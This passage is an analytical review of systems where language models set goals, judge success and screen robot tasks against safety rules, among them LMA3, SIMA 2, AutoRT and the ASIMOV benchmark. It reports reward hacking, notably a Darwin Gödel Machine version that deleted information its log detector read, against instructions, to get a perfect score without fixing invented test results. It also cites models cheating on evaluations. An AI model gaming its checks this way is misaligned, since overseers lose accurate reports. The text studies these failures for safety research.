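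A judge from another model family should be less likely to favour the proposer's style. OMNI-EPIC used GPT-4o to judge tasks written by Claude, although Faldor et al. didn't test whether this reduced bias. A further step is to use a panel of models. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) uses several models as reviewers to compare automated research systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, so a panel of five may provide much less than five independent opinions.

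Any judge needs testing on goals whose right answer is already known. Beel and colleagues tried this with only two ideas they knew were not new, and the AI Scientist approved both. The designer of a household robot could regularly add a few tasks known to be uninteresting, such as rearranging the silverware, and describe some plainly and praise others lavishly. If the judge starts to accept them, people can correct it before the robot spends weeks practicing tasks nobody wants.

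## LMA3 and SIMA 2: models that set goals and score success

The AI Scientist's reviewer judged a project after it was finished. In LMA3 and SIMA 2, a language model judges whether each attempt at a goal succeeded, and the agent trains on those judgments. If the model marks a failed attempt as a success, the agent learns to repeat the mistake.

### LMA3: one model in three roles

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, tested LMA3 in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen. In each episode, the agent has 25 steps to pick things up, open containers, and cut or cook ingredients such as potatoes and parsley. The game offers 143 actions but gives the agent no goals and no reward. GPT-3.5 supplies both by playing three roles:

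- **Relabeller:** It reads a record of the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whatever the agent was trying to do. The prompt asks for "the most interesting, impressive, novel or creative" ones.
- **Goal generator:** It reads the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved, then combines two to four of them into a new goal.
- **Success judge:** It decides whether the agent achieved the goal, each of its parts, and everything on the relabeller's list.

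Relabelling lets the agent learn from failure. If a household robot tries to load the dishwasher but only opens it, the relabeller can record "open the dishwasher" as an achievement, and the robot has learned to do so.

LMA3 learns by storing, for each goal, the shortest sequence of actions that the judge has accepted. The kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, so replaying a sequence always has the same result. For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picks goals at random from those it has already discovered. After that, the goal generator sets its goals.

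LMA3 discovered about 9,000 differently worded goals in 10,000 episodes, including "refrigerate the yellow apple", "pack potatoes and apples in the dishwasher" and "waste food". The count overstates the variety, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" would count as two goals.

As a separate check, Colas and colleagues wrote a list of 69 goals, such as slicing a yellow potato or opening the fridge, and a program that could recognise each one. After training, they used the program to search the agents' stored sequences, which achieved an average of 98% of the goals over five runs. An agent trained on the list reached 100%. This test didn't rely on the language model, which makes it fairly convincing, although most of the 69 goals need only one or two actions beyond finding the right object.

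The relabeller seems to have done more of the goal selection than the goal generator. Adding the generator increased variety only slightly, and almost all of its goals were recipes. Replacing the eleven simple achievements in the relabeller's prompt with more elaborate ones, such as "open three containers", produced a larger and more lasting increase in variety. As in OMNI, the model's choices depended heavily on the examples people gave it.

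### How often LMA3's judge was wrong

The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human labels for 100 attempts. The judge rejected 9% of the 56 real successes and passed 9% of the 44 real failures. It wrongly passed only about four attempts, so the true rate of false passes could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

False passes do lasting damage in LMA3 because it keeps the shortest sequence that passes. Suppose the agent has a genuine six-step way to slice and fry a potato. If the judge passes a four-step attempt that skips the slicing, that attempt replaces the genuine sequence, and only a sequence shorter than four steps can replace it. If ten different failed attempts each have an independent 9% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass is 61%.

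Timing errors can have a similar effect. The relabeller reports the step at which the agent achieved each goal, and LMA3 stores the actions up to that step. In one worked example in the relabeller's prompt, the player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the sample answer gives step 84 for cutting it, so a sequence that ended there would leave out the slicing.

Colas and colleagues also report how well agents mastered the goals they had discovered, but the same judge decided which attempts counted as successes, so those figures include its mistakes.

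### SIMA 2: learning from scored video

The SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, applied a similar loop to three-dimensional video games. SIMA 2 is an agent from Google DeepMind, built on the company's Gemini model. It watches the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. It first learns from recordings of people playing, then from tasks with automatic checks. After that, it can continue in a new game as follows:

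1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives the agent a task that it can probably achieve from where it is.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

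The task setter also has access to the scores, so it can assign more practice on weak skills. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that the agent's experience can be used to train the next version of SIMA, so if the judge scores an attempt too highly, the error could affect later versions too.

The researchers tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on, and in environments created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds.

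| Test | Who set the tasks | Reported gain | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA, fixed tasks | People | From success on less than a quarter of the tasks to success on all of them | Gemini's scores |
| ASKA, progress through the game | Gemini | Got much further than before, and built a shelter within an hour | People gave the trained agent instructions and saw how far it got |
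| Genie 3 | The researchers chose a set in advance | Higher scores on nearly all training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in new environments | Gemini's scores |

In the first and last tests, the same model scored both the training and the final results. In the fixed ASKA tasks, the agent's average score eventually passed that of experienced human players. But the agent had trained for many rounds to satisfy this judge, and the players, who had not, may also have lost points for wandering. In the Genie 3 test, the agent's gains carried over to new scenery, though a habit that fooled the judge could also carry over.

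The SIMA Team had a more independent measure available. For ASKA, they had written programs that detect success from on-screen text and used them to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, but they don't report results from these programs for the self-improvement experiments. They adjusted the judge's instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, but they don't give the judge's error rate.

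The progress test is the best evidence that the agent improved, because the game itself determines whether there is a shelter. It is also the clearest test of tasks set by Gemini. But it provides little evidence about how Gemini judges what is interesting, because the researchers told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress, including crafting and building.

### How a 5% error grows

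A judge that wrongly passes 5% of failures may sound good enough for training. Whether it is depends on which failures it passes.

For example, the household robot learns to clear the table by sweeping the plates onto the floor. In its first 1,000 attempts, it tries to carry the plates 960 times, succeeding 200 times, and sweeps them onto the floor the other 40 times. The judge sees only the tabletop, so it passes all 40 sweeps but catches the 760 failed attempts to carry the plates. It therefore passes 5% of the 800 failures.

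Suppose training makes each approach as common in the next round as it was among the attempts that passed, and the robot gets no better at carrying plates. Sweeping always passes, while carrying passes about 21% of the time, so the ratio of sweeping to carrying grows by a factor of 4.8 each round.

| Round | Attempts that sweep | Attempts the judge passes | Attempts that really succeed | Failures the judge passes |
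|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 17% | 34% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 60% | 11% | 55% |
| 4 | 82% | 86% | 4% | 85% |
| 5 | 96% | 97% | 1% | 97% |

The judge's scores for the robot have risen from poor to excellent, but the robot has almost stopped clearing the table. The judge has not changed. Its error rate rose only because training produced more and more of the one failure it can't detect. An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date a few rounds later.

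Random errors would do much less harm. If the judge passed 5% of failures at random, sweeping would pass 5% of the time and carrying about 25%, so the ratio of sweeping to carrying would fall to about a fifth of its previous value each round. We can't tell from LMA3's 9% figure which kind of error its judge made.

The example is also pessimistic in one respect, since a real robot would probably get better at carrying. If it soon carried plates without fail, sweeping would stop spreading but wouldn't disappear, because the judge would still pass it every time.

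### When the agent defeats the success detector

An agent can exploit a success detector without intending to deceive. In the table example, training reinforces whatever behavior the detector passed. More capable agents can also interfere with the detector itself, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a well-documented case.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as OMNI, describes a program that writes code and can rewrite its own. The system tests each new version on programming problems and archives those that still work. It can build later versions from any version in the archive, but is more likely to choose higher-scoring ones. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on one test, SWE-bench, rose from 20% to 50%.

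The manipulation occurred in a separate experiment. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the program's language model sometimes invented results for tests it had not run, and the program later took these results as evidence that its code worked. The researchers asked the system to fix this problem and scored each version with a detector that searched its logs for signs of invented results.

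In 150 rounds, one version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed information that the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave it alone, so the detector found nothing wrong. Since the archive favours high scorers, this version was more likely to have descendants than the one that made real progress.

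The detector was ordinary code, so this was not an error in a language model's judgment. People had also chosen the goal. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the system, and they report that manipulation was more common when the code was visible, but give no rates. They found the problem by reading the system's record of changes to each version. The case shows that such manipulation can happen, but one experiment with three programming tasks can't show how often. Later systems such as Hyperagents can even edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), so their designers have more to protect.

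There is also evidence from other settings that a detector can apply its rule perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reported increasingly clear examples of recent models trying to cheat on its tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions built to study how models trained by reinforcement learning find strategies that obey the rules but defeat their purpose. In 32 of them, the rules come from real regulations, with the amendments that closed known loopholes removed.

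### When the proposer learns what the judge likes

A proposer can exploit the judge of interest in a similar way, as OMNI warned. The agent may do exactly what the goal asks, and the success detector may be right to pass it, even though the goal wasn't worth setting.

LMA3 and SIMA 2, like OMNI, don't test this, because neither trains its proposer on a judge's approval. The closest evidence concerns a chatbot's style. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a chatbot with a reward model (a model that scores answers) meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the chatbot learned to mention them.

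Nobody wanted the chatbot's goblins, but they were an easy way to raise the score, like saluting the kettle in the earlier example. This is only an analogy, because the chatbot was answering users, not choosing goals for an agent.

SIMA 2's task setter isn't trained on approval, but it can still choose the wrong tasks if the success judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly passes an agent's attempts at crafting, the task setter treats crafting as a strength and assigns less practice. The agent stays bad at crafting, and its scores don't reveal the problem.

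### When the proposer and judge drift together

In LMA3, the same model proposes goals, describes what the agent achieved (relabelling) and judges success. The success judge rechecks the relabeller's claims because the relabeller might invent some, but this check would not catch a misunderstanding that both share. SIMA 2 uses Gemini models for the agent, the task setter and the judge.

Shared mistakes can lead to drift only if the judge changes too. GPT-3.5 stayed the same throughout LMA3's training, and only the list of goals and stored sequences grew. Suppose instead that the household robot's owners use one model to propose and judge chores, and retrain it every month on the chores it approved. If the model starts with a slight preference for chores that put things in straight lines, it will propose and approve more of them, and training on them will make next month's preference stronger.

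This is harder to notice than a proposer that exploits a fixed judge. A fixed judge might score some goals too highly, but people could still compare new goals with old ones by the same standard. When the proposer and judge change together, the standard changes too, and the sixth month's model gives high scores to chores that the first month's model would have rated as silly.

The goblin case includes part of this loop. MIRI reports that OpenAI used the chatbot's outputs to train new models, and that several models became fixated on creatures. This shows a preference passing from one model to the next through training data, but not a proposer and a judge changing together. LMA3 and SIMA 2 didn't test that either, because neither retrained its judge on the judge's own decisions.

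### Remedies and their costs

An executable check, a program that reads the state of the world, isn't affected by wording and takes very little compute, but it is hard to write. The SIMA Team could read the exact positions of objects only in research environments. For commercial games, people had to write each check by hand using text and colours on the screen, so the checks covered only tasks that leave such signs. The team later made these checks stricter, for example by requiring a message to stay on screen for several seconds, and the earlier SIMA agent's success rate fell.

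People can't write every check in advance for goals that an agent invents. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* has a language model write each goal directly as code for a reward function. This removes the gap between a goal's description and its check, but it doesn't ensure that the code rewards anything useful. OMNI-EPIC's faulty cube task shows how easily generated code can measure the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds another requirement, that the agent must not be able to alter the check or the records the check reads.

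**Held-out human ratings.** People can rate attempts that the system never uses for training. This is the most direct way to check the judge, but it is slow. The SIMA Team collected five ratings per video for the tasks that people judged, because raters didn't always agree. Measuring a 5% false-pass rate to within about two percentage points takes roughly 400 real failures, or 2,000 ratings at five each.

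Checking only the attempts that the judge passed takes much less work. In the first round of the table example, sweeps are 5% of failures but 17% of passes (40 out of 240). A person who watched 20 randomly chosen passes would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one sweep. The owners wouldn't learn the judge's exact error rate, but they would know what to fix. They would have to repeat the check during training and test the judge on different videos from the ones they used to adjust it.

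A judge from another model family, as in OMNI-EPIC, should share fewer of the proposer's mistakes. But the LMA3 and SIMA 2 experiments don't measure this benefit, because neither includes a version with models from different developers. Most of the cost comes from extra queries. An LMA3 run of 10,000 episodes already cost about $240, and Colas and colleagues estimated $22,400 for a run long enough to train a large neural network.

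Using a separate judge does little to prevent exploitation, because the agent then trains on that judge's mistakes. Requiring two judges to approve works better, but only if they make different mistakes. If each independently passed 5% of failures, both would pass only 0.25%. But if the agent sweeps everything onto the floor and both judges are given the same image of an empty table, both will pass it, so adding a camera pointed at the floor would help more than adding a second model.

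**Periodically retraining or replacing the judge** removes weaknesses that the agent or proposer has learned to exploit. OMNI proposes a version of this, in which human ratings continue to be collected, but it has not been tested in any of these systems. The faster an exploit spreads, the more often the judge needs to be renewed. In the table example, if the judge were replaced after five rounds, the robot would already have almost stopped carrying plates.

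Renewing the judge also takes work beyond collecting new ratings. Scores from the old and new judges aren't directly comparable, so the designer has to score some of the same attempts with both to see whether the agent is still improving. The new judge also has to recheck what the old one accepted. Without this check in LMA3, a four-step recipe that skips the slicing would stay in memory as the best way to fry a sliced potato, and the goal generator could keep building new goals on it.

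## AutoRT: screening a robot's proposed tasks against written safety rules

The judges in LMA3 and SIMA 2 decide whether an agent achieved its goal, but they don't check whether the goal was safe. AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system that collects training data with real robots, uses a language model to propose tasks and screens each one against written safety rules before a robot attempts it.

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) write that AutoRT is, to their knowledge, the first system in which robots controlled by a language model drove around real buildings, proposed their own goals and acted on them. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts in four office buildings, following more than 6,650 different instructions. At the busiest times, over 20 robots ran at once. Each supervisor usually watched three to five robots.

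### From camera image to accepted task

Each robot has one arm, a camera and a mobile base. When a robot stops at, say, a kitchen counter, a vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects. In one of the paper's examples, these are soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.

The system also picks at random how the robot will act. A person can control it remotely, a simple program can pick up a single object, or the robot can use RT-2, a learned model that turns images and instructions into movements. The chance of human control depends on how many robots each person supervises. If one person supervises three robots, that chance has to be below one in three.

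Suppose the system has picked human control. A language model receives the scene description and the rules, and proposes ten tasks, including "wipe the counter with the sponge" and "wring out the cloth" (both invented here, but typical). The model then receives a second prompt, which repeats the rules and summarises what each control method can do, with instructions to assign every task to a method or give a reason for rejecting it. It assigns the wiping to the human operator and rejects the wringing because it takes two arms. The system then chooses at random among the tasks assigned to the operator, who can still refuse.

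Operators completed 82% of their 3,060 attempts, while RT-2 completed under 5% of 936. The picking program made the other 73,293 attempts and succeeded in 21%. Without an operator, then, the robots mostly picked things up, which limits how much harm a bad task could have done.

### The rules and the physical safeguards

Ahn and colleagues call their rules a robot constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers using written principles. There are four kinds of rule:

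- **Foundational rules** adapt Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human, must protect itself, and must obey orders, in that order of priority.
- **Safety rules** forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical objects.
- **Embodiment rules** forbid lifting anything heavier than a book and attempting anything that needs two arms.
- **A guidance rule** passes on an optional human command, such as "collect gardening tasks".

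Ahn and colleagues put self-protection above obedience, the reverse of Asimov's ranking, because people were more likely to request something that would damage the robot than to be endangered by it. They also removed Asimov's ban on allowing harm through inaction, since the robots could do so little.

They don't rely on the rules alone, because a language model may ignore its prompt. Several safeguards work outside the model:

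- A robot pauses if the force on its joints exceeds a threshold.
- A physical emergency button disengages it immediately.
- Each robot has to stay within a fixed area.
- At least one person keeps all the robots in sight, unless a barrier surrounds them.
- Staff remove objects that would be unsafe for a robot to handle.
- Operators check each task before carrying it out.

### How well the filter worked

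To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled 259 tasks the system had proposed in 64 scenes. They counted a task as acceptable if it was safe and possible for the robot. The proposer already had the rules in its prompt, and 228 of its tasks (88%) were acceptable. The filter passed 214 tasks, of which 200 (93%) were acceptable.

Despite that small improvement, the filter missed 14 of the 31 unacceptable tasks. It also rejected 28 acceptable ones, so most of its 45 rejections were mistakes. Ahn and colleagues would rather reject too much than too little, which makes sense when a wrong rejection only means the robot gets less practice. But only the human operators stopped the 14 unacceptable tasks that the filter missed. The paper doesn't separate dangerous tasks from impossible ones, so we can't tell how many of the 14 could have hurt someone.

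All 14 errors came from the prompt for human-operated tasks, which rules out "boring pick and place" and calls for complex, creative movements. AutoRT therefore uses something like interest as a criterion when it proposes tasks, although the rules decide what passes. Ahn and colleagues attribute the errors to the prompt's demand for variety. The other two prompts also leave less room for error because they allow only simple patterns, such as "pick" followed by an object.

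A harder test used five scenes containing people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. The researchers varied both prompts, and in one version asked the proposer for tasks like "pick pen and poke person". The first three columns of figures show how many of the remaining tasks were acceptable. The last two show the errors of the filter with rules, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Proposer's prompt | No filter | Filter without rules | Filter with rules | Unacceptable tasks missed | Acceptable tasks rejected |
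|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 2 of 36 | 0 of 13 |
| Contains no rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 41 | 1 of 9 |
| Contains the rules | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 5 of 15 | 10 of 35 |

(For the bottom row, the paper gives the share of unacceptable tasks caught as 26/39, or 67%. The fraction seems to be a misprint for 10/15, which is also 67% and fits the other counts.)

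Without the rules, the filter did nothing useful, even though its prompt still contained worked examples of rejected tasks. Adding the rules only to the proposer's prompt raised the share of acceptable tasks from 18% to 70%.

The filter did best against the prompt designed to produce unsafe tasks, probably because tasks such as poking someone with a pen obviously break the rules. It missed a larger share of bad tasks when the proposer also had the rules. Any bad tasks left in that case are ones the language model has already failed to screen out, and a filter with the same rules is likely to miss them too. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five scenes and about 50 tasks per prompt.

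### What the rules cost in variety

Ahn and colleagues did measure diversity, because varied data was the purpose of the project. For instructions, they turned each one into a vector of length 1 and averaged the distances between them. If θ is the angle between two such vectors, the distance is

√(2 − 2 cos θ),

which is 0 for identical vectors and about 1.414 for vectors at right angles. AutoRT's instructions averaged 1.100 or 1.137, depending on which model described the scenes. The best of three earlier datasets with tasks designed by people averaged 1.073. A distance of 1.073 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.42, and 1.137 to about 0.35, so the gain is modest.

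They also scored how far each attempt's images were from clusters of earlier images, and AutoRT's data was again more varied. In a side experiment, the robot read this score aloud and its supervisor rearranged the scene to raise it, ending up with crooked tables and overturned recycling bins. Ahn and colleagues present this as a benefit of live feedback, but rearranging the scene is also an easy way to raise a novelty score without finding more useful tasks.

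None of these comparisons removes the rules, so the paper doesn't show how much they reduce variety, though its error counts give a partial answer. The filter rejected 12% of the acceptable tasks (28 of 228) in ordinary scenes and 29% (10 of 35) in the difficult scenes with rules in both prompts. If these acceptable tasks were mostly unusual ones, the loss of variety would be greater than the percentages suggest.

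The rules also exclude whole groups of useful tasks. In one example with scissors and a fire extinguisher, the filter rejected nine of ten proposals, including cutting a piece of string and moving the extinguisher to a safety cabinet. It allowed only turning the extinguisher to check its label. For the household robot, a strict ban on electrical objects would rule out loading the dishwasher. Ahn and colleagues wrote these rules for the robots they had. A more capable robot could have looser rules, but somebody would have to decide when to change them.

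### Writing rules from imagined accidents

Ahn and colleagues wrote their safety rules by hand, so the rules cover only hazards that somebody thought of. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to have models write the rules instead. The process starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The first model then writes several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and a rule against the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

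This produces far too many rules for one prompt. A merging step keeps a rule only if it adds something new and doesn't conflict ethically with the rules already kept.

In another process, a language model revises individual rules. It invents a case in which following the rule would be wrong, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases. For example, a robot that follows Asimov's First Law literally might refuse life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

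### Measuring agreement with people

The ASIMOV benchmark includes questions from the same process, along with others based on hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. People labelled 1,140 of the instructions as desirable or undesirable. A model decides whether each instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of its answers that match the human labels.

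Sermanet and colleagues also ran a version in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution. This tests how much the written rules affect the model's answers. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Reversed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
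| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good Person" after one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| The same 32 after five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. With a normal prompt, that constitution, which is as long as a short novel, scored only about four points above the model's own judgment. The two-line "Good Person" did slightly better. The 32 generated rules did worse than no rules until the system amended them, but amending Asimov's laws made them perform worse.

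Long constitutions were more useful when the model's values were reversed. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a model can follow a specific rule, such as not leaving a fenced area, without any view about what is good. A short instruction to be good, however, depends entirely on the model's understanding of goodness.

Like the agreement figure for OMNI-EPIC's success detector, the score combines two kinds of error, which here are missed dangers and safe tasks wrongly rejected. AutoRT's test also provides the two error rates separately, which a robot's designer would need because only missed dangers are likely to injure anyone.

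### Where newer models stand

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark and tested models available in September 2025. Five people answered each question about text and video, and the researchers removed questions on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the remaining answers more reliable but also removes borderline cases, which a filter will still have to classify.

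Given a short text description, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, which is the task of a goal filter. The top models scored 74% when asked whether an action would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the risk. They were also worse at recognising danger in video, where GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower than for text and Claude's was 27% lower.

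The models had the most trouble applying a robot's physical limits to a picture. In one type of question, the prompt might state that the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, then ask the model to point to objects the robot can safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included a forbidden object. Training a Gemini robotics model on 200 such examples reduced its error rate below that of every other model in the comparison. But the test and training examples came from the same process, so the improvement might be smaller with ordinary photographs.

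A model can also recognise a hazard and still act on a dangerous instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test run in AI2-THOR, the simulator used for OMNI's kitchen. Agents refused only 5–10% of hazardous household instructions. In another test, AGENTSAFE, even models with strong perception refused almost none. These are older agents, and they were told to carry out the tasks rather than asked whether the tasks were safe. The results still support AutoRT's use of a separate step that only accepts or rejects tasks.

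Google DeepMind released a newer robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people, and describe the model stopping a humanoid robot when someone came near. These are the developer's own results, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

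The release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test closer to AutoRT's filter. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

### Vague rules and conflicts between them

AutoRT's prompt shows how hard it is to apply a simple rule consistently. The safety rules forbid tasks involving living things and electrical objects, yet in the filter's worked examples, watering a plant and putting beans into a coffee grinder are acceptable. Both are sensible tasks, but the model has to infer which exceptions the researchers would allow.

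Generated rules have the same problem. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. Another rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would be absurd in most homes, but Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare facility might want it. They recommend that people edit the rules for each place where a robot works.

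Rules can also conflict. Suppose someone orders AutoRT's robot to pass the scissors. The foundational rules require obedience unless it would injure a person or endanger the robot, while a safety rule forbids sharp objects. The ranking covers only the foundational rules, so it doesn't settle this case. The prompt's general instruction to avoid any violation probably makes the model refuse. Refusing is the safer error here, but it would be the wrong choice if someone needed the scissors to cut a cord tangled around a child's neck. Sermanet and colleagues leave a full method for finding and resolving conflicts to later work.

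### Hazards outside the task description

A model can apply every rule correctly and still miss a hazard because it lacks information about the scene. AutoRT's proposer works from a written description, and Ahn and colleagues warn that this description may include objects that aren't there or be less accurate when images are blurred. If the description omits a knife under a cloth, the proposer can't know that "pick up the cloth" is dangerous.

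The filter has even less information, because the prompt that Ahn and colleagues print gives it the list of tasks but not the scene description. It would treat "move the chair" the same way whether the chair was empty or someone was standing on it. Giving the filter the camera image would help, but the results from Jindal and colleagues suggest that it would still miss hazards.

*STAGE* (2026), which studies the gap between what an instruction means and what a robot does, warns that a robot may pass safety checks on its tasks and still behave unsafely because of errors in perception or control. AutoRT has force limits and emergency buttons for these cases.

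### Harm from a series of harmless tasks

AutoRT checks each task separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of tasks. Suppose the household robot moves a stool to the window on Monday and opens the window on Tuesday. Neither task breaks a rule, but a toddler can now climb out. The tasks could happen in either order, so a rule against either one would forbid a normal chore without addressing the danger.

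Newer work has begun to test longer plans. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes tests that hide a risky step in a multi-step plan, and *PlanGuard* (2026) proposes a guardrail for such plans. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include 540 tasks that test safety over a longer period. They argue that rule-following and yes-or-no questions are not enough to assess whether a model understands hazards.

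This is harder when a robot sets its own goals, because there may be no plan to check. The robot chooses one task at a time, perhaps after forgetting the previous one. To catch the danger at the window, the filter would need a record of what the robot had already moved and a prediction of what the next task would make possible for everyone in the house, including the toddler.

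## Whether a filter for interest can also filter for values and safety

AutoRT's filter exists to stop dangerous tasks. Most of the other filters exist to save training time, so any protection they give against harm is a side effect. How much protection to expect depends on which goals we want to keep out. A safety filter removes goals whose pursuit could cause harm, and a value filter removes goals that people would not endorse on reflection, even if nobody would get hurt. For example, a goal of reading the owner's diary would pass most of the household robot's safety filters, but a value filter should remove it.

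The table compares the main systems.

| System | Where the filter sits | What the model has to decide | What it compares a goal with | Does the prompt mention harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Proposer | What to do next | The current situation | Not directly; one of two prompts excludes goals that are "not desirable" |
| OMNI, Crafter and BabyAI | Judge of a fixed list | Which tasks are interesting | Tasks the agent does well | No |
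| OMNI, kitchen | Proposer | Three learnable and interesting tasks | Tasks the agent can and can't do | No |
| OMNI-EPIC, first model | Proposer | The next learnable and interesting task | Similar tasks, both learned and failed | Yes, in one instruction |
| OMNI-EPIC, second model | Judge, before training | Whether the task meets any of five criteria | The ten most similar tasks | No |
| The AI Scientist, first version | Proposer, which marks its own ideas | How interesting, feasible and novel the idea is | Earlier ideas and published papers | Not in the marks; a later review form covers ethical concerns |
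| AutoRT | Judge, before the attempt | Whether the robot can do the task and whether a rule forbids it | Written rules and the robot's abilities | Yes, at length |

### From interesting to acceptable

An interest filter could still keep out harmful goals if the goals people find interesting were nearly always acceptable ones. An argument for this needs four premises:

1. Human writing records what people find interesting.
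2. A language model trained on that writing reproduces the judgment.
3. What interests people is worthwhile.
4. What is worthwhile is acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues defend the claims about human writing and language models, and their definition of "interesting" includes being worthwhile. They don't claim that worthwhile goals are always acceptable, and they begin the OMNI paper by saying that the benefits of more powerful AI depend on solving its safety problems. But anyone who uses an interest filter as the only check is relying on something like the whole argument, including the step from worthwhile to acceptable.

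People write about what interests them, including poisonings, bank robberies and shipwrecks. Readers of a detective novel can find an ingenious murder interesting without wanting anyone to commit one. Human writing also records disapproval, as when a newspaper condemns a robbery. A model trained on this writing has probably learned to judge both what people find interesting and what they disapprove of, but a prompt about interest calls for only the first judgment.

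The evidence that models reproduce human interest is mixed. Some predict average ratings of contest problems well, but most models that played the potion game chose differently from people. Neither experiment offered a harmful option. Matching human interest more closely could even make a filter less safe, because a model that fully shared our fascination with disasters would give high ratings to goals that lead to them.

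The rest of the argument depends on what "worthwhile" means, and in OMNI it means worth learning. According to the BabyAI prompt, a wide range of skills would prepare the agent for whatever "someone might ask it to perform". By that standard, picking the neighbours' lock is worthwhile, because it teaches fine control and the neighbours might ask for help if they are ever locked out. Interesting goals are plausibly often worthwhile in this sense, but many goals that are worth learning from are not acceptable.

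"Worthwhile" could instead mean worth doing once we have considered all the consequences. Worthwhile goals are then acceptable almost by definition, but we no longer have much reason to think that interesting goals are worthwhile. So the argument that interesting goals are acceptable works only if "worthwhile" has a different meaning in each step.

### A pathogen, a backup and a prank

Suppose an automated laboratory considers designing a novel pathogen. Virologists might find the project fascinating, and some of the results might help with vaccines. The project is clearly worth learning from, but a machine clearly should not decide to do it by itself. The developers of the AI Scientist warned of a similar danger if such a system were connected to a robotic laboratory. Many people would lose interest in the project once they understood how many it could kill, but comparing it with earlier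 tasks for novelty does not require a judge to consider those deaths.

An interest filter can discard worthwhile goals, including ones that protect people, such as testing the smoke alarm. Confirming that the family photographs can still be restored from a backup is dull, but it may be the most valuable thing a household agent does all month. OMNI's Crafter prompt teaches the model to label repeats of a mastered task as boring, and a backup check is useful only if the agent repeats it. This example shows that some worthwhile goals aren't interesting, which is compatible with the premise that interesting things are worthwhile.

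OMNI's filter chooses which tasks the agent should practise. An agent that has learned to check backups doesn't need more practice, so it makes sense for the filter to drop that task. But if the same filter also decided what work the agent does, the agent would check the backups once, mark the task as mastered and never do it again.

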